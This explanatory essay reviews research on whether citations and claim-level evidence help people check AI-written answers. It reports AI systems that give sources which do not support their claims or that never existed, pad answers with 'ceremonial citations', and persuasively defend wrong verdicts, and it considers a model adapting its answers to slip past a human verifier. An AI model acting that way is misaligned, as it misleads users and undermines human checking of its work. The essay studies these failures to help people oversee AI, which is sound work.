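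Martin-Boyle and colleagues had 26 researchers and engineers at NASA edit AI drafts about Mars exploration, once with PaperTrail and once with an interface that linked sentences to source text. Participants trusted the model less after using PaperTrail, with an average rating of 3.68 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.22 after using the other interface (p = 0.015).

Neither result shows whether the links helped people trust right answers more and wrong answers less, because both results average trust over a mix of right and wrong answers.

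### Confirmed claims and visible gaps

PaperTrail used red cards to mark what an answer had omitted, while the oncology interface linked the claims in a recommendation to guidelines. PaperTrail's participants were asking about four papers of 11 to 16 pages each. A short answer has to leave out most of what such papers contain, so even a good one probably came with many red cards. In the oncology interface, if guidelines supported most of the claims, a clinician reading through them would have seen one confirmation after another, with nothing to show what the recommendation had omitted.

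This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tested it. A test would need to compare two versions of the same interface, one that shows only the confirmed claims and one that also shows the gaps.

The experiments also use different baselines. Martin-Boyle and colleagues compared PaperTrail with an interface that already had source links. Adams and colleagues measured their rise from a baseline below the traditional explanations, so the rise includes any benefit people get from having an explanation at all.

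PaperTrail was also slow and crowded. Participants rated its usability 4.48, compared with 5.05 for the ordinary links, and one called its response times "excruciatingly slow". In both conditions, people who found the interface less usable also trusted the model less, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.73. The questionnaire was about the model, not the interface, but some of the lost trust could be irritation at waiting a minute and a half for each answer.

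Links can raise people's trust in an answer without supporting it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which citations raised people's stated trust in AI answers even when they were randomly selected.

The trial's abstract gives only the overall percentages, so we can't tell from it whether the clinicians' extra trust was deserved. That depends on how many of the recommendations were wrong and which ones the clinicians trusted. Suppose that 20 out of 100 recommendations were wrong and that clinicians trusted 66 of the 100. Trusting 66 right ones would show excellent judgement, but trusting 53 right ones and 13 wrong ones, about two thirds of each, would mean that they couldn't tell the difference.

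Some indirect evidence comes from the medical fact-checking system by Vladika and colleagues, which six of the trial's authors also worked on. Hallucinations were rare in that system, but its check missed many of them. If the trial's recommendations were about as reliable, most of the added trust was deserved, but a false claim that passes such a check looks the same to a clinician as a true one.

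### What edits to a draft can show

Martin-Boyle and colleagues also measured how much people relied on the drafts. Average reliance was 0.73 with ordinary links and 0.75 with PaperTrail (p = 0.313), on a scale where 1 means the participant left the draft untouched. They conclude that people became more sceptical but didn't act on it.

A count of changed words can't show that without a record of which words needed changing. The researchers didn't plant errors in the drafts or list the ones Google's Gemini model had made.

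One participant made no edits but asked the chatbot questions to check the accuracy of its responses. If the draft was sound, leaving it alone was the right decision, but someone who left it alone without checking would get the same score. Another participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint", and spent less time revising as a result.

A subject expert could have marked the factual errors in each draft beforehand and counted how many remained in each participant's version. The count wouldn't capture everything, since a comparison of four papers has no single correct text, but it would show whether participants had left in wrong figures and invented findings.

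Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer three explanations for why trust fell and reliance didn't. Learning the interface may have taken attention away from editing. People may have become suspicious of the model but reassured by a system so open about its sources. Or PaperTrail may have raised trust in some people and lowered it in others, so the effects on editing cancelled out. The last explanation would be more convincing if trust ratings had varied more with PaperTrail, but their standard deviation hardly changed (1.22 with ordinary links and 1.24 with PaperTrail). The standard deviation of reliance scores did rise, from 0.21 to 0.29.

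In the PaperTrail study, people who trusted the model more also kept more of its draft when they used ordinary links (a correlation of 0.57), but not when they used PaperTrail (0.06). The researchers suggest that the detailed claims may have broken the connection between people's general trust in the model and how much they edited its draft. The evidence is weak because the study had only 26 people. A rough test that treats the two correlations as independent gives a p-value of about 0.05 for the difference.

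The study's conditions discouraged checking. The researchers advised participants to spend about twenty minutes on each task, and over half the participants mentioned the lack of time. The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 participants, for reasons such as rushing through without using the system, typing gibberish or reporting that slow responses had kept them from engaging. The remaining 26 were therefore more patient than the full group, but they still clicked on an average of only about 12 items with PaperTrail and 8 with ordinary links, a difference that could be due to chance.

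### Adopting good advice and resisting bad advice

Chanda and colleagues were able to count right and wrong decisions, because they used multiple-choice questions with known answers. Their system, CORA, answers questions about skin diseases and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions, which gave 736 decisions. For each question, the physician

1. chose an answer alone;
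2. saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, and rated each passage as supporting that answer or not;
3. kept or changed the original answer.

CORA linked the passages to the answer as a whole, so it isn't a claim-level interface like PaperTrail. But a multiple-choice answer makes only one claim, such as a diagnosis, which makes this difference smaller.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 percent before they saw CORA's answers to 82.6 percent afterwards. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. As a group, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

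The average conceals two kinds of decision, which Chanda and colleagues separate with a pair of rates from earlier research on reliance. In plain terms, they are:

adoption = wrong answers changed to CORA's right answer ÷ all cases where the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right

resistance = right answers kept ÷ all cases where the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong

The physicians had 64.3 percent adoption (110 of 171 cases) and 64.6 percent resistance (31 of 48). Good judgement requires both rates to be high, because a physician who always copied CORA would have 100 percent adoption and no resistance, and one who ignored it would have the reverse.

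Both rates changed sharply with the physicians' own ratings of the citations:

| Physician's rating of the citations | Adopted CORA's right answer | Resisted CORA's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |
| None supports it | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

When physicians believed that a citation supported CORA, they accepted 77 percent of its corrections, more than twice the rate when they didn't. But they also gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases (65 percent) when CORA was wrong. Once they found a citation convincing, CORA's accuracy made only a modest difference to whether they switched.

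The 92 percent in the bottom row is less impressive than it looks, because physicians who saw no support mostly kept their own answers, whether right or wrong. In the 75 cases in that row, CORA was right 50 times and the physician 25 times. The physicians kept 23 of their 25 right answers but also rejected 33 of CORA's 50.

The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 percent. The physicians were right in 82.6 percent, so they would have done better by copying CORA every time. They rejected 61 correct suggestions and 31 wrong ones. In another six cases, they changed a right answer to a wrong one even though CORA had agreed with them, perhaps through second thoughts or a slip.

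This is a weak argument for copying CORA. The researchers drew the questions only from those the system classified as having enough evidence, fewer than half of the original set, and it may do worse on the rest. The accuracy score also counts every mistake equally, although a missed cancer matters far more than a poor choice of cream for a mild rash.

### Did the citations change their minds?

The physicians' ratings did help predict whether CORA was right. On questions rated by three physicians, CORA was right 92.9 percent of the time when most of them saw at least one supporting citation, and 65.8 percent of the time otherwise. It is therefore reasonable to trust an answer more when its citations seem to support it, but doing so misleads people when that answer is wrong.

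The citations may not have caused physicians to switch. Chanda and colleagues recorded how each physician rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, but didn't assign supportive citations to some physicians and unsupportive ones to others. A physician who was already unsure of her own choice may have read the passages more generously, while one who was certain may have dismissed them. In both cases, the rating would partly reflect a decision she had nearly made. Physicians were instructed to judge the passages without regard to whether they thought CORA was correct, but people can't always separate those judgments.

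The study had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the links. It also had no group that simply thought about each question again. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would better isolate the effect of the links by pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, share only its topic or contradict it, and leaving some answers without a citation. The figures on resistance are also imprecise because they are based on only 48 decisions. The 95 percent interval for the 34.8 percent figure runs from about 17 to 53 percent.

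An earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) seems to conflict with these results. According to Martin-Boyle and colleagues' summary, it found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while checkable sources reduced over-reliance on incorrect answers and supported reliance on correct ones. In CORA, by contrast, sources that looked supportive were associated with more over-reliance.

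The two findings are compatible because they compare different things. Kim and colleagues measured the effect of adding sources to an answer. Everyone in the CORA study had sources, and the study compared people who found them convincing with people who didn't. Adding sources could reduce over-reliance overall because many sources fail to support a wrong answer and readers notice. The few that seem to support it could still mislead the people who read them.

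Chanda and colleagues attribute the harmful cases to passages that are on topic but don't establish the answer. Suppose a question describes a facial rash caused by lupus, and the system mistakes it for rosacea and recommends a rosacea cream. A passage that recommends this cream for rosacea would be accurate, and a physician could fairly say it supports the treatment. The mistake is in the diagnosis, which the passage doesn't address.

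Dividing the answer into claims might help. "The patient has rosacea" and "This cream treats rosacea" would be separate claims, with the passage attached only to the second. The physician would see that the first had no supporting evidence, or that its evidence described a different rash. But the interface can show this only if the extractor lists the diagnosis as a claim, and an answer that only names the cream leaves the diagnosis unstated. A checker with a loose standard for relevance could also attach the passage to both claims.

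The physicians had more help with reading than most users get. They had to rate every passage before continuing, and the interface highlighted the relevant sentences. It also hid the names of the textbook and guidelines, so the physicians couldn't defer to a famous source. It is hard to predict what the results would be in ordinary use, where a physician may read less and recognise the publisher.

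### Passages and verdicts

An interface can show readers the source passage so they can judge a claim themselves, or it can give them a model's verdict on whether the claim is true. Many claim-level interfaces do both. Experiments that separate the two suggest that verdicts save time, but that wrong verdicts cause most of the harm to readers' accuracy.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) ran an early comparison in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, using the version of ChatGPT available at the time. Eighty online workers, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Half of the claims were true. One group had no help, one had ten Wikipedia passages, and one had a short explanation from ChatGPT, based on the same passages, that declared the claim true or false. ChatGPT judged 78 percent of the claims correctly.

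| Help | Correct on all claims | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

People were about as accurate overall with the explanation as with the passages, and they took 1.01 minutes per claim with the explanation, compared with 2.53 with the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, they were less accurate than people given neither, and less accurate than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so the wrong ones evidently didn't make them suspicious.

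The study tested remedies with the other two groups. One group saw both the passages and an explanation that cited them, much as in a modern AI search product. The other read two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. Both remedies reduced over-reliance, but neither made people more accurate than the passages alone. A weakness of arguing both sides is that the model has to invent a case against a true claim. In one of Si and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT argued that Neptune's 14 known moons contradict the claim that the planet has more than 13.

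Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on facts that an AI had extracted from documents. In it, 162 members of the public checked tables of answers about three news articles on endangered animals. Each table had five entries, such as the study's location, the threats to the animal and the main finding. About 30 percent of the answers were plausible false ones that the researchers had prompted a model to write. One group could open the whole article. A second could open the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and a third could open a language model's explanation of why the answer was or wasn't correct.

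The groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. Their acceptance rates did, and together the two measures reveal how people handled right and wrong answers. If exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong, then

share of wrong answers rejected = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) ÷ 0.6

For the third group, accuracy was 0.808 and acceptance 0.865, so the share is 0.5 − 0.057 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.41. The middle columns below come from this calculation and a matching one for right answers, so they are approximate:

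| Support | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 85.7% | 91% | 74% | 45.8 seconds |
| Three passages | 83.1% | 84% | 81% | 33.0 seconds |
| Model's explanation | 80.8% | 98% | 41% | 25.4 seconds |

People who read the model's explanation accepted nearly every right answer and more than half of the wrong ones. Irons and colleagues found that they were significantly worse than the other two groups at detecting wrong answers. They also reported the most trust in the AI, at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people who read the whole article and 4.3 for people who read the passages. The most trusting group caught the fewest errors, which is a reason not to treat the rise in trust in the oncology trial as a benefit in itself.

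This problem would be even harder to see in overall accuracy if wrong answers were rarer. Suppose only 60 out of 1,000 answers were wrong and people behaved as they did in the experiment. Readers of the model's explanation would accept about 36 wrong answers and reject about 18 right ones, making 54 mistakes in total. Readers of the passages would accept only about 12 wrong answers but reject about 150 right ones. Readers of the explanation would be much more accurate overall, yet they would accept three times as many wrong answers. For a table of drug doses, the passages would still be the better choice, because accepting a wrong dose could hurt somebody, while rejecting a right one only means checking it again.

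The experiment probably exaggerates the harm that a model's verdict does. Irons and colleagues prompted the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. It sometimes explained that an answer was incorrect anyway, but it must often have defended mistakes. Participants had read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. A checker with a neutral prompt would defend fewer errors. People might still accept the errors it did defend, as they did with ChatGPT, which was asked only whether the claim was true.

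Some of the planted errors were also easy to catch with the text at hand. For example, one wrong answer placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. The researchers discarded responses from people who hadn't opened the supporting information, so the results describe only people who had.

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in a trial with 111 novice medical students, some of whom were given AI explanations while making diagnoses. Misleading explanations made the students less accurate, while correct ones didn't significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. The confidence of students who read misleading explanations also didn't reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

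Designers can also display the model's confidence so that readers know which claims to doubt. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite one laboratory study in which such cues reduced over-reliance and another in which they helped people catch errors. In a further experiment they cite, marking uncertain words reduced over-reliance but often slowed people down and didn't consistently improve their reliance overall. Both results can be true because a cue that makes people doubt everything will raise one of the CORA study's two rates, resistance to wrong answers, and lower the other, adoption of right ones.

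### Answers that are lists

Irons and colleagues' participants had the most trouble with answers that were lists or summaries, such as the threats to an animal. On simple answers, such as a location, the kind of support made no significant difference to accuracy. On lists and summaries, people who saw the whole article were significantly more accurate than people who saw the model's explanation. People who saw the passages scored in between, but not significantly lower than those who saw the article. This comparison wasn't planned in advance, so it needs repeating.

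The passages probably fell short because three paragraphs don't always cover every item in an answer. One correct answer listed predators, changes in spring weather and the resulting loss of eggs and chicks as threats to the capercaillie, a large woodland bird. A reader whose three paragraphs mentioned only the predators would have to decide whether the rest was false or just missing from the excerpt. Irons and colleagues suspect that such readers tended to reject the answer, which would explain why the passages group rejected so many correct answers.

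A claim-level interface would treat each threat as a separate claim and search for passages on each, so the reader could accept the claim about predators and look further into the one about weather. None of the experiments in this section compared this with giving readers a single set of passages for the whole list. The closest evidence comes from the test of Traceable Text, in which links helped readers of flawed medical summaries. But the questions in that test led readers to the errors, while a person checking a list of threats has to decide which one to doubt without that help.

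## Do people open the links in the products they use?

Most experiments on linked evidence give people a reason to read it. In the CORA study, physicians had to rate every passage before continuing, and Irons and colleagues discarded responses from people who hadn't opened the supporting text. People using ordinary products can ignore the links, and records of Google searches suggest that they almost always do.

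### What the products display

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above the search results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) puts their audience at 2.5 billion people a month. In April 2025, an overview on a desktop computer highlighted up to three sources on its right, with a "Show all" button for the rest, while a phone might display no sources until the reader tapped "Show more", according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026). Google advises readers, in small print under each overview, to double-check the answer, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 Miami Herald article that first appeared in the New York Times.

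Other products also cite several pages per answer. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) reports that, on about 600 prompts each, ChatGPT averaged 6.9 citations, AI Overviews 12.1, and Perplexity, a search engine that answers in prose, 16.4. The citation format can vary within one product. When journalists tested Google's Gemini assistant in 2025, some answers had references in the text, some had links and some had neither.

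Even when an app summarises the reasoning trace, the summary can be long; Chen and colleagues report that Claude's can contain dozens of steps. Of the nine experienced users in their study, two said they read traces "often", six "sometimes" and one "rarely". These users were chosen for their familiarity with reasoning models and were describing their own habits, so the rate among ordinary users is probably lower.

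### One visit in a hundred

In March 2025, 900 US adults let researchers record every web address they visited. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 12,593 of these (18 percent) produced an AI summary. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports what people did immediately after seeing the results:

| Next action | Results with an AI summary | Results without one |
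|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

In the remaining visits, people searched Google again or went to a site that wasn't in the results.

The rate for any single link is even lower, at about one in 300. A typical summary has three links, and Pew recorded one next action per visit, so each of those clicks opened only one source.

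Pew probably missed some clicks. The researchers didn't have the pages that people saw in March, so they repeated the searches in April, when a summary might have cited different sources. They also counted only the first three links in each summary. But even if they missed two clicks for every one they counted, the rate would be only 3 percent.

Summaries appear more often for long searches and questions, and people might click less after those searches anyway. Chapekis and colleagues at Pew tested this by fitting a statistical model to the same data. For a short search that wasn't a question, the odds of clicking a result were still about half as high when there was a summary. They note that this association doesn't prove the summaries caused the drop.

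A later experiment provides better evidence that AI Overviews cause people to open fewer pages. Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen recruited 1,065 people who used Chrome on a desktop computer, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The participants installed a browser extension that removed AI Overviews from Google for a randomly chosen group and left Google unchanged for the rest. The researchers report in ProMarket that over two weeks in early 2026, overviews reduced clicks on unpaid results by 39.8 percent and raised the number of searches with no click by 34.5 percent, but didn't change how often people searched. These figures don't show how many of the lost clicks would have been attempts to check a fact.

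UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites a more recent analysis by the research firm SparkToro, which covers all Google searches, with or without an AI answer. It found that as many as 68 percent of US searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to a website.

All of these records come from Google. People who open ChatGPT or Perplexity have chosen to ask an AI, and they might check its sources more often than people who get a summary without asking for one. Or they might trust the AI more and check less often.

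### What a missing click means

A person who doesn't click a link may trust the summary, or she may not care enough to check it, for example if she asked when Hubble was launched only because a film mentioned it. She may also have seen the evidence without opening the link, if a NASA headline beside the summary includes the year 1990. On a phone, she may not have seen any links.

The rise in ended sessions is just as ambiguous, because people stop searching when they have an answer and also when they give up. Clicks are ambiguous too, since someone who opens a cited page may be checking a claim or looking for a recipe or a longer article.

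A low click rate would matter less if people clicked mainly when a summary was wrong. Pew didn't grade the summaries, so we can't tell from its data whether they did. But the low rate limits how much checking could have happened. If one summary in ten contained a mistake, and every recorded click was on one of those, people would still have opened a source for only a tenth of the faulty summaries.

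### Whether the cited page supports the text

Opening a link helps only if the page contains the evidence. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, tested this with the BBC in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers to news questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found significant sourcing problems in 31 percent. A sourcing problem could be a cited page that didn't contain the claim, an answer with no source, or a false or uncheckable statement about where the information came from. Some links led to pages that had never existed.

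Gemini accounts for much of the total. Its rate was 72 percent, compared with 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would be about 18 percent. In 42 percent of its answers, Gemini gave no link to a specific page. The wording of the questions may have made Gemini's results worse, because each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and Gemini often credited the broadcaster but linked to another source. The answers date from May and June 2025, so the results are for older models.

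Three audits from 2026 used software to check individual statements in AI Overviews. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered trending searches, about half of them on sport. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, used difficult factual questions from a standard test called SimpleQA. Agnoli and colleagues used questions about health. Their failure rates differ widely:

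| Audit | Sample | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 98,020 claims in 7,491 overviews | No cited page supports the claim, or cited pages contradict it or each other | 11% of claims |
| Webb | 4,876 claims in 1,609 overviews | The cited passages don't support the claim | 33% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 12,175 statements with citations that the software could check | The pages cited for the statement don't support it | 43% of statements |

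Part of the difference comes from the tests. Xu and colleagues passed a claim if any page cited anywhere in the overview supported it, even in broader terms, so a reader who opened only the nearest link might not find the evidence. Webb's stricter test compared each claim only with the exact passages that the links pointed to. The health questions also averaged 44 words, much longer than an ordinary search, which made them harder to answer from a single page.

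The checking software also makes mistakes. Agnoli and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones on 100 statements. The verdicts differed on 19, and in 16 of those the software had rejected a statement that people thought the page supported. The 43 percent in the table is already corrected for this. Xu and colleagues' software matched human verdicts in 98 of 100 cases, but it couldn't read Facebook, YouTube and similar sites, so it would have rejected a claim whose only support was a video.

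Xu and colleagues' overviews contained about 13 claims each, so even the lowest rate, 11 percent, means an average of 1.4 failures per overview. In most of these failures, the cited pages didn't mention the claim, and in about a quarter, a page contradicted it. For example, one overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

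Some answers have no link to open. In the health audit, 327 of 3,481 overviews cited nothing. Citations were missing more often when readers had more reason to check. The overviews cited nothing for 17.6 percent of the questions that Agnoli and colleagues classed as high-risk, which included possible emergencies, but for only 6.4 percent of the low-risk ones. A fifth of all statements in the audit were factual claims without a citation.

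Webb found that 91 percent of the overviews answered the question correctly, but only 39 percent were correct and had every claim supported by their sources. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble real searches. Oumi, the company behind the audit, has a commercial interest in the result because it offers tools for building this kind of checker.

Webb also compared two versions of Gemini on the same 158 searches. With the newer one, the share of all answers that were correct rose from 89 to 94 percent, but the share that were correct and contained an unsupported claim rose from 37 to 56 percent. The Miami Herald article describes the last two figures as shares of the correct answers, but those shares would be about 42 and 60 percent. The sample is small, but the result suggests that links don't necessarily improve as answers do.

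Three cases from the same article show that opening the links exposes some errors but not others. Google said Bob Marley's house became a museum in 1987, but the right year was 1986. The overview linked to a Facebook post with no date, a travel blog that was vague about the year and a Wikipedia page that gave both years, so someone who opened all three still couldn't have settled the question. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google replied that there was no record of it, but linked to the organisation's own list, where a reader could have found his name. In the third case, the journalist Thomas Germain published a made-up story about winning a hot-dog-eating contest. Google repeated the claim a day later, and a reader who checked the link would have found it confirmed.

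Agnoli and colleagues similarly found that, across their whole sample, how well an overview's statements matched its sources had no relation to its accuracy under physicians' criteria. A source may also be AI-written. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to four AI search products and ran the cited pages through a detector, which classified about 16 percent of them as AI-generated. Such detectors can be wrong, but a reader who follows a link to check an AI answer against something a person wrote may sometimes find more AI-written text.

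### Evidence without a click

If people seldom open links, a product could put the evidence where they are reading. Under each claim, it would quote the sentence cited to support it, with the author, the date and a link to that place on the page. The model could shorten the quotation but not add to it, and software could check the wording against the source. In the Hubble example, NASA's date of 1990 would appear under the model's 1992, and a reader could notice the conflict without deciding to check.

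Readers can already catch an error without opening a link when a contradicting headline happens to appear near the answer. Late in 2025 Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. He read in the AI overview that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death. Just below was a newspaper headline about the mystery surrounding it, and Punwasi saw the contradiction without opening the article.

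Quotations also identify a person or organisation responsible for the words, which a model's paraphrase doesn't. They work best when someone has already stated the fact clearly. If a patient asks for a comparison of three drugs in simple language, there may be no such statement to quote. The model then has to write the comparison itself, and quotations can support only the individual facts in it.

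The main objection to quoting a source for each statement is clutter. The health overviews averaged 283 words and about seven statements, so adding a 40-word quotation for each statement would roughly double their length, which is a lot on a phone. PaperTrail, which displayed evidence for each claim, scored lower on usability than ordinary links.

Showing more sources can also make an answer look better researched than it is. The EBU report describes a Perplexity answer about the Gulf of America that listed nine sources and used three. The others included articles on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak in 2012. Journalists at several broadcasters worried that such lists overwhelm readers and create a false impression of quality. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called references that don't support the text "ceremonial citations".

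Quotations would make some of this padding easier to spot, because a reader can see that a quoted sentence about train seats is irrelevant without opening a link. To save space, a product could quote evidence only for claims where a mistake would be serious, though software would then have to decide which claims those are. Showing that a claim has no evidence would take little space. One of the health overviews advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, and none of the pages it cited gave that advice. If the overview had included a space for a quotation under every instruction, the one under that advice should have been blank, unless the model filled it with a loosely related sentence about head injuries.

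## Can checking some units justify accepting the whole answer?

A reader who opens a few links and finds nothing wrong may want to accept the rest of the answer. Whether that is reasonable depends on how many claims she checked, how she chose them and how likely she was to notice an error.

### Spot-checking twenty claims

Suppose an answer contains 20 claims and one is false. A reader who checks five at random has a 25 percent chance of picking the false one. If three are false, her chance of picking at least one of them is about 60 percent. The general formula is

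chance of finding an error = 1 − C(n − k, m) ÷ C(n, m)

Here n is the number of claims, k is the number of false ones and m is the number she checks. C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m claims out of n, and C(n − k, m) is the number of those choices that include no false claim. With three false claims, 6,188 of the 15,504 possible sets of five contain only true claims, so she misses all three errors about 40 percent of the time.

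The formula assumes that she recognises a false claim whenever she checks one. If she does so only 70 percent of the time, the 25 percent falls to 17.5 percent:

| Claims checked out of 20 | One false claim | Three false claims | One false claim, recognised 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 60% | 17.5% |
| 10 | 50% | 89% | 35% |
| 15 | 75% | 99% | 52.5% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 70% |

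A clean result from five checks is therefore weak evidence. Suppose half of all such answers have no false claims and half have exactly one. Five checks that find nothing raise the chance that an answer is free of errors from 50 percent to 57 percent if the reader never misses an error, or to 55 percent if she misses 30 percent of them.

Readers don't choose which claims to check at random. A reader who suspects exact dates and checks them first will do better than the table shows if dates are in fact more likely to be wrong than other claims. She may do worse if she checks the claims with the clearest links, because false claims are less likely to have a clear source.

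### Steps that depend on each other

In a list of twenty facts about Hubble, the launch date can be wrong and the name of the shuttle still right, so a reader can discard the date and keep the other nineteen claims. But in a chain of reasoning, one false premise can invalidate every step that uses it.

Suppose a 20-step solution starts with four recalled facts, and the other 16 steps build on them. If one of the facts is false, checking five random steps finds it 25 percent of the time, while checking the four facts first always finds it. But the error could also be in a later step. If p is the probability that it is in one of the four facts, a reader who checks those and one later step finds it with probability

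p + (1 − p) ÷ 16

If errors are spread evenly, p is 0.2 and the result is 25 percent, no better than choosing units at random. If half of all errors are in the facts, the result is 53 percent. Checking premises first finds more errors only when premises are wrong more often than other steps.

Checking premises first can be the better choice even when errors are spread evenly, because a false premise usually does more damage. An error in a branch the model abandoned may not affect the answer. With a premise graph, a reader can trace back from the answer and ignore the steps it doesn't use. If the answer uses only eight of 20 steps, checking five of those eight gives the reader a 62.5 percent chance of finding a single error among them.

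If a reader can check the conclusion itself against an outside source, as with Hubble's years in orbit, that one check can be more useful than many checks of the steps.

### True claims that mislead

Even checking every claim may not be enough to justify accepting the whole answer. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) describe a biography of Dick Hanley that a Llama model wrote from Wikipedia passages. It combines the birth date of a swimmer, 1936, with the death date of a man of the same name in American football, 1970. Each claim has a page that supports it, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100 percent even though it treats two people as one.

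Chiang and Lee's own score groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person and checks the whole group against that person's page. Grouping the claims this way lowered the score of a biography that mixed three men called John Hemming from 100 to 71 percent. They chose 500 shared names to provoke this mistake and used models that are now old. Even then, ChatGPT made it much less often than the open models did. But an answer can make the same mistake without a shared name, for example by combining one study's success rate with another study's side effects.

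The false part of the Hanley biography is an unstated claim that the two dates belong to the same man. An extractor could add this as a separate claim, but it would have to identify which combinations matter. Twenty claims form 190 pairs, too many for a reader to check one by one.

Omissions are harder still. An omitted fact isn't among the n claims in the formula, so a reader has no chance of selecting it, however many displayed claims she checks. Researchers who study omissions start from a list of what the text should contain. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, did this for discussions between several copies of a language model:

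1. GPT-5 divided the background to a disputed question into atomic facts and marked as critical those whose omission could change someone's judgement.
2. Each copy received some of the facts and a position to argue.
3. After each round, a language model looked for the facts in what the copies had written.

After three rounds on news topics, GPT-4.1's text was missing 68 to 73 percent of the critical facts, depending on which copies could read each other's messages. Qwen 3.5's was missing 28 to 30 percent. Some of these omissions may be harmless, since a participant has little reason to repeat a fact that everyone has already read. The labels are also debatable, because human annotators agreed with them only about 77 percent of the time. But someone who read only the last round could check every claim in it without learning what was missing.

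*What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) takes a similar approach to news previews, using the full context of the story to judge whether a preview misleads by leaving something out. A reader who has the source can do the same on a small scale by picking findings from it and looking for them in the answer. If a paper has ten important findings and the answer omits two, checking three at random gives her a 53 percent chance of finding an omission. But she has to know which findings are important, and the check won't reveal omissions from papers the system never retrieved.

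### A review with a known risk of error

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* sets out conditions under which a limited number of checks justifies accepting a claim. Zhang and colleagues borrow the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, where a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier. Here the prover is a language model, and their mathematics allows it unlimited computing power. The verifier is a person with limited time who sometimes makes mistakes. She can ask for details, but if the model revises the claim, the review starts again.

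In one example, a conference organiser asks a model for a schedule of ten sessions, and the model claims that its schedule has no conflicts. Before questioning the model, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet. Each session has to suit its speakers and room, which makes 10 requirements. No two sessions may clash over a speaker or a room, which adds 90, two for each of the 45 pairs.

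She then picks one of the 100 requirements at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If Lee's keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and Lee's panel starts at 10:15, the check fails whatever the model answers. One failed check is enough to reject the schedule. If the schedule contains a conflict, each random check has at least a 1 in 100 chance of finding one. The model can't lower that chance by being persuasive, because it can't change the list or the records.

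To decide how many passed checks are enough, the organiser needs an upper limit on the chance that a faulty schedule passes one check:

p = 1 − c × d

Here d is the chance that a check exposes the fault if she carries it out correctly, and c is the chance that she does. With d at 0.01 and c at 0.9, p is 0.991. She accepts the schedule once n checks have passed, where n is large enough that pⁿ is at most δ. She chooses δ as the risk she is willing to take of accepting a false claim. Zhang and colleagues prove that her risk is then at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers to her earlier questions.

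To reduce the risk to 5 percent, she needs 332 passed checks. If she picks at random in only one round out of five and follows her suspicions in the rest, she needs 1,663, because only the random checks have a guaranteed chance of finding the conflict. Going through the whole list once would take 100 checks and would find any conflict if she made no mistakes.

More checks also make it more likely that a good schedule will be rejected by mistake. In each round, the model has to supply usable details and the person has to check them correctly. The guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is found by multiplying these two chances together across all rounds. If the model always supplies usable details and the person checks them correctly 90 percent of the time, the guaranteed chance after 332 rounds is practically zero (0.9 to the power of 332).

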